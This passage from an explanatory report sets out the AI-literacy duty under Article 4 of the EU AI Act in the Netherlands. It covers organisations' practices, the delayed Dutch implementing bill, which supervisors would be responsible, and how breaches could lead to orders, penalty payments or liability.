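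Two charts in the guide show the shares of "yes", "somewhat" and "no" answers, but the accompanying text doesn't link the percentages to the answers. The shares were 54%, 35% and 11% on whether AI literacy was on the agenda at board level, and 45%, 33% and 22% on whether the organisation monitored it. Anyone quoting the share of "yes" would need to check the colours in the original charts.

Whatever the order, no more than 54% gave an unqualified "yes" to the question about the board. The AP wrote that only "a small part" of the organisations monitor progress, which fits 22% best and is hard to reconcile with 45%. Many organisations were still experimenting with baseline measurements and ways to evaluate.

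The AP promised a targeted survey of Dutch organisations and a second seminar for 2026. It does not appear to have published any survey results by early December 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the seminar took place. In February 2026, when the 2024 text still applied, the AP published a paper that named sufficient AI literacy as a core condition for using generative AI (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026).

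Interviews give a better idea of what goes wrong. *White paper AI-geletterdheid* (2025), by the consultancy PBLQ, is also based on the 2024 text. It draws on anonymous interviews with nine public bodies, including a municipality, a province, an executive agency and a ministry. Anonymity probably made them more candid, but the paper doesn't say how many had each problem.

Many organisations had not formally assigned responsibility for AI literacy, so the work depended on separate initiatives and enthusiastic individuals. One interviewee called this "een soort polderbenadering" (a kind of polder approach), after the Dutch habit of governing by consensus. Responses to the AP's call for input described a similar pattern, in which an employee becomes interested, reads up on the subject and takes it to colleagues or management. That is a good start, but without a budget or a board decision, the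 work can end when the employee changes jobs.

One-off courses are also a problem, because training can be out of date within months. Interviewees told PBLQ that AI literacy dies "een snelle dood" (a quick death) when an organisation treats it as a box to tick, however hard compliance teams try to make the subject attractive. People then take the course because they must, and learn how to use AI without learning much about its risks. Velasco and colleagues similarly say that company training tends to focus on productivity. Employees trained this way can write excellent prompts and still not notice when a system's output is misleading.

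Organisations knew that roles differ, and many offered training to one specific group or made it compulsory for that group, but they feared that others would fall behind. PBLQ advises a basic course for everyone with further modules for each role, which also fits the 2026 text. It also recommends setting measurable learning goals from the start, since an organisation without them can't tell later whether its approach worked.

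The civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, have a comparable problem. In September 2026, their oversight committee, CTIVD, reported that they were developing and using AI faster than they were putting rules, safeguards and AI literacy in place. *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (CTIVD, 2026) summarises the committee's 2025–2026 investigation. The committee also found that the services had no central direction or central overview of their systems, so they would struggle with the first step of the AP's plan.

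The committee was looking at systems for intelligence work, which the Act's national security exclusion probably covers, so its findings are not evidence of a breach of Article 4. But the exclusion depends on a system's purpose and does not cover a whole organisation. If the AIVD also used a text assistant for ordinary office letters, that use could still fall under Article 4. The CTIVD did not address this question, and its summary does not mention the AI Act.

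## Who supervises the duty and what a breach can lead to

As of early December 2026, no Dutch authority can enforce Article 4. The government wants to give this task to the AP and two financial supervisors, the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM) and De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), but its bill does not appear to have reached parliament. Under the April 2026 draft, these supervisors could order an organisation to take AI literacy measures and make it pay if it misses the deadline. They could not fine it merely because its staff know too little about AI. The duty already applies, and a lack of training can already count against an organisation in a privacy investigation or a lawsuit.

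### Three dates and an unfinished bill

Three dates are easy to confuse:

- 2 February 2025, when the duty in Article 4 began
- 2 August 2026, when the AI Act's general rules on national supervision and enforcement began to apply
- the day on which Dutch supervisors receive their powers, which nobody has set yet

The August date often given as the start of enforcement applies only in countries that had appointed a supervisor by then. The AI Act required member states to appoint one by 2 August 2025, but the Netherlands still had not done so at the end of July 2026.

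The government knowingly accepted this delay. In a letter to the lower house of 20 April, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026), the state secretary wrote that the cabinet preferred a careful design to one finished on time. The state secretary added that an EU regulation applies directly, so organisations have to meet their obligations even while nobody can enforce them. An employer that has done nothing since February 2025 has been in breach all that time.

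The public consultation on the bill closed on 1 June 2026. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, the cabinet then has to approve a revised version and send it to the Council of State, the government's legal adviser. The bill goes to parliament only after the Council has given its advice and the government has found all the money for it. Both houses must then pass it. The article on entry into force in the April draft, *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, contains only the placeholder "PM".

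Funding may delay the bill the longest. On 17 November 2026, El Boujdaini, Kathmann and a third member of the lower house noted in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig* (2026) that the government had reserved no money for this supervision from 2028. Their motion asks the government to find out what is needed and to report before the spring budget memorandum of 2027. It is unconfirmed whether the house adopted the motion. If the government settles the funding in that memorandum, the bill can hardly become law before the second half of 2027. This estimate is based on the remaining steps, as no official source gives a date.

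Members of parliament have asked what happens until then. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the right-wing party JA21 asked which powers supervisors have in the interim and how the cabinet would prevent an enforcement gap. The Christian democratic CDA asked about legal certainty for companies and citizens, and the liberal VVD asked whether the European Commission might hold the Netherlands to account for being late. Any Commission procedure over the delay would be against the Dutch state and would not make employers liable.

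A court would have to look at the text in force at the time of the incident. If an untrained employee caused harm in March 2026, that would be the 2024 text, even if the court hears the case in 2028. For an incident in October 2026, it would be the 2026 text. The draft bill predates the 2026 text, but it refers only to "artikel 4", so a supervisor appointed under it would enforce the article as it now stands.

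### Which supervisor an organisation would face

The cabinet plans to appoint ten market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check compliance with the AI Act and enforce it. Most of them would deal only with particular products or sectors. The draft bill names three for Article 4: the AP, the AFM and DNB. A later ministerial regulation would set out which organisations each of them supervises.

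The AFM expects to supervise the AI literacy of employees at firms it has licensed, according to its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening*, an assessment for the finance minister dated 11 June 2026.

| Organisation | Likely supervisor for Article 4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage adviser, insurance broker or investment firm with an AFM licence | AFM | The AFM's own expectation |
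| Bank, insurer or pension fund with a DNB licence | DNB | Inferred from the AFM's expectation |
| University, municipality, housing association, shop | AP | Neither financial supervisor licenses them |

The AFM has licensed about 6,600 firms, of which some 6,300 are advisers and intermediaries, so the typical firm is a local mortgage adviser. A bank would have two supervisors for the AI Act. DNB would probably look at the AI literacy of the bank's staff, while the AFM would check whether the bank's chatbot tells customers they are talking to a machine.

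Different supervisors could read the same vague article differently. The AFM raised this concern about credit providers, some of which hold a licence from DNB and some from the AFM. The draft requires the supervisors to sign a cooperation protocol and interpret the Act's terms as uniformly as possible. The AP and the economic affairs ministry, through its digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI), would coordinate.

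A separate AP board member would be in charge of the AI Act, and no decision under the Act could pass without that member's vote. The AP would also have to keep this work apart from its privacy work. A university could therefore receive questions about AI literacy from one part of the AP and about a data leak from another.

For high-risk AI in the courts, the draft appoints supervisors from within the judiciary to protect judges' independence, but it makes no such exception for Article 4. Read literally, the draft could let the AP supervise the AI literacy of court staff, unless the ministerial regulation excludes them.

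### What a supervisor could order

Article 3.6 of the draft bill allows each supervisor to issue a *last onder bestuursdwang* for every part of the AI Act assigned to it, including Article 4. This is an enforcement order that requires the offender to end the breach. If the offender does not, the authority may do the work itself at the offender's expense. The order suits a breach like an illegal shed better than untrained staff, since the AP is unlikely to train the university's staff itself and charge the university for it.

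Under article 5:32 of the *Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, the general act on administrative law, an authority that may issue this kind of order can normally choose a more practical one instead, the *last onder dwangsom* (order with a penalty payment). The draft doesn't mention this option because the general act already provides it. The authority sets a deadline, an amount for each period or each breach, and a maximum. An organisation that complies before the deadline pays nothing.

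Suppose the fictional university had never trained the ten people who work with its admissions test. The AP could order it to train them within three months, with a penalty of 5,000 euros for each week of delay, up to 50,000 euros (invented figures). If the university finished three weeks late, it would owe 15,000 euros. If it never trained them, the penalty would stop at 50,000 euros, but the AP could then issue a new order with a higher penalty.

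The purpose of such an order is to end a breach or prevent it from happening again. An employer that had no measures in 2026 but has good ones when the supervisor gets its powers is therefore unlikely to receive one.

The draft would also make supervisors' inspectors *toezichthouders* under general administrative law, who can demand information and inspect business records as far as they reasonably need to. Supervisors could charge organisations for costs connected with their work, at rates that a minister still has to set. The draft ties these charges to "the AI systems" for which a supervisor is responsible, so it is debatable whether they could cover an investigation into staff training.

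### Why poor literacy alone would not bring a fine

The AI Act's fines of 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover do not apply to poor AI literacy, despite a common claim that they do. Article 99 lists the obligations these fines cover, and the literacy duty in Article 4 is not among them. The Act lets member states set penalties for other breaches, so a national law could introduce a fine for Article 4, but the Dutch draft does not.

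The omission of Article 4 looks deliberate. In Article 3.7, which lists what supervisors may fine, the drafters added a series of obligations missing from the European list, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment, so they had evidently gone through the Act looking for gaps. The explanatory memorandum published with the draft may give their reasons. The version that goes to parliament may differ.

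The table shows the maximum fines for the most relevant breaches. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones.

| Conduct | Maximum fine under the April 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Taking no suitable literacy measures (Article 4) | None; order or penalty payment only |
| Giving a supervisor incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
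| Assigning an incompetent overseer to a high-risk system, once Article 26 applies | €15 million or 3% |
| Using a prohibited AI practice | €35 million or 7% |

The row on misleading information is relevant to whoever keeps the training file. At the university, seven of the ten people who work with the admissions test spotted every misleading score. That result is not a breach, and the university can report it to the AP without risking a fine. But if the AI officer changed the figure to ten, or added a name to the attendance list afterwards, the university could be fined for giving the AP false information.

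A breach of Article 4 may also lead to a large fine indirectly. Apart from the enforcement order, Article 3.5 of the draft bill lets a supervisor impose corrective measures, which the recipient must comply with. Article 3.7 lets the supervisors of high-risk systems, including the AP, the AFM and DNB, fine those who don't comply up to 15 million euros or 3%. The wording doesn't limit the fine to measures about high-risk systems, so the AP might be able to order a shop to train its staff and then fine it for refusing.

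A literal reading may allow a fine, but the power sits in a paragraph about high-risk systems, and courts don't readily accept a fine that the law does not clearly provide for. The question is worth settling before the bill becomes law. Even on the widest reading, the shop would be fined for defying the supervisor after a warning and a chance to comply.

Under the draft, financial firms face less risk of bad publicity than they are used to. The AFM complained that the draft gives it no power to publish warnings, measures or sanctions under the AI Act, and asked for that power because publication makes its supervision under financial law much more effective. If parliament agrees, an order about AI literacy could damage a broker's reputation more than its finances.

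### When something has gone wrong

For most organisations, the more realistic risk is that somebody asks about training while investigating an incident, such as a data leak or a rejected applicant. The lack of training then helps explain why the incident happened or who is to blame. The Bundesnetzagentur's warning about the duty of care concerns this situation.

The AP can already act under privacy law, without using Article 4. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat stressed that the AP has broad enforcement powers under the GDPR when algorithms process personal data unlawfully, unfairly or without transparency. The GDPR also requires suitable organisational measures to secure personal data. If a student counsellor pastes medical notes into a public chatbot, the AP can ask what instructions the counsellor had received. If there were none, it could fine the university for poor security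 under the GDPR.

Financial firms are similarly exposed. The AFM already supervises whether they run their business in a controlled and sound manner, and an adviser who copies an AI tool's mortgage advice without checking it could raise doubts about that. The draft would also let the AFM and DNB use confidential information from their ordinary supervision in their AI Act work, and pass it to the AP. A weakness found in a routine inspection could therefore lead to questions about AI literacy.

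Training could also affect the size of a fine for another breach of the AI Act. Supervisors would have to apply the factors in Article 99, which include whether the offender was negligent and which technical and organisational measures it had taken. An employer that had prepared its staff could therefore be fined less than one that had not for the same mistake with a high-risk system.

The outcome of a civil claim is harder to predict. Suppose an applicant loses a place at the university because of a misleading score. Under Dutch tort law, she would broadly have to show that the university acted unlawfully, that the rule it broke protects people in her position, and that the breach caused her loss. Article 4 supports the second point because it requires organisations to consider the people on whom they use a system. Causation is harder to prove, because the lack of training did not cause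 her loss if even a well-trained employee would have missed the error.

A good training file also has limits as a defence. Dutch employers are generally liable for their employees' faults at work, however carefully they trained them. The university can use the file to show that it was not careless itself, but the applicant may still win if an HR employee wrongly ignored an obvious error.

An error alone doesn't prove that the training was inadequate, so a court or supervisor would look for a connection between the incident and a gap that the organisation could have known about. For example, if one of the three people who failed the university's practice files went on to score applicants alone, the university's own record would be the strongest evidence against it. Organisations still have reason to keep such records, and good reason to act on the results.

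### Is the 2026 text still enforceable?

The Dutch law firm ICTRecht expects little to change in practice under the 2026 text, but thinks enforcement will become harder. The European legislator defended the change by arguing that strict obligations burden smaller enterprises.

The simplest case is an employer that has taken no measures even though its staff use AI every day. A supervisor could order it to take measures without deciding how much its employees should know.

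A university that gives all 402 people the same half-hour module has taken a measure, so the supervisor would have to show that the module ignores what the ten people who score applicants need to know. The supervisor's case seems strong, although the university could reply that Article 4 doesn't prescribe any particular course.

The hardest case is an employer that has a sensible plan for each role but gets disappointing results. A supervisor can no longer object that the level of AI literacy was insufficient. Even under the 2024 text, that objection was weaker than it looks, because the law never defined a sufficient level and the supervisor would have had to do so first.

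So ICTRecht is right about enforcement, mainly for this last group, but the loss is modest. A supervisor could still reasonably ask for the inventory, evidence of the measures for each group and the reasons for choosing them, but could not require a certificate, an AI officer or a pass mark for every employee.

The same limits apply to an order. An order to train the HR staff to recognise misleading scores before the next admissions round stays within Article 4. But if the order required all ten to pass the test, it would demand a guaranteed result, and the university could challenge it in court.

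The legislator's concern for small firms is partly justified in the Netherlands. About 95% of the firms the AFM expects to supervise are advisers and intermediaries, many of them presumably small, and a two-person office had no good way to find out what a "sufficient level" was. The threat of fines can't have been much of the burden, though, because the Dutch draft never contained a fine for Article 4, even when the 2024 text still applied. Small firms mostly lacked clarity, and the 2026 text gives them only part of it. They now know that they don't have to guarantee a level, but not how much support for their staff is enough.

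An order must describe what the offender has to do, and an inspector who can't derive this from the law will hesitate to issue one. In its June assessment, the AFM called the AI literacy rules generally worded and found their impact hard to estimate while the Omnibus negotiations were still going on.

A lack of capacity may limit enforcement more than the wording of the duty does. The AFM had budgeted for four full-time posts for all its work under the AI Act and concluded that this was too few. Monterie (2026) reported in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* that the AP will have 56.8 million euros in 2027, 3.1 million less than in 2026. In the Tweede Kamer, the left-wing party PRO warned that without enough money the AP would have to choose between its tasks.

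The AP would probably not put AI literacy first when choosing what to enforce. The duty has no fine of its own, and the AP would also have to supervise prohibited practices and most high-risk uses, where the harm can be much greater. For AI literacy, the AP has made raising awareness its priority, and its guides and seminars fit that approach. Once it has its powers, a complaint or an incident is more likely to prompt it to investigate an organisation than a routine check of training records.
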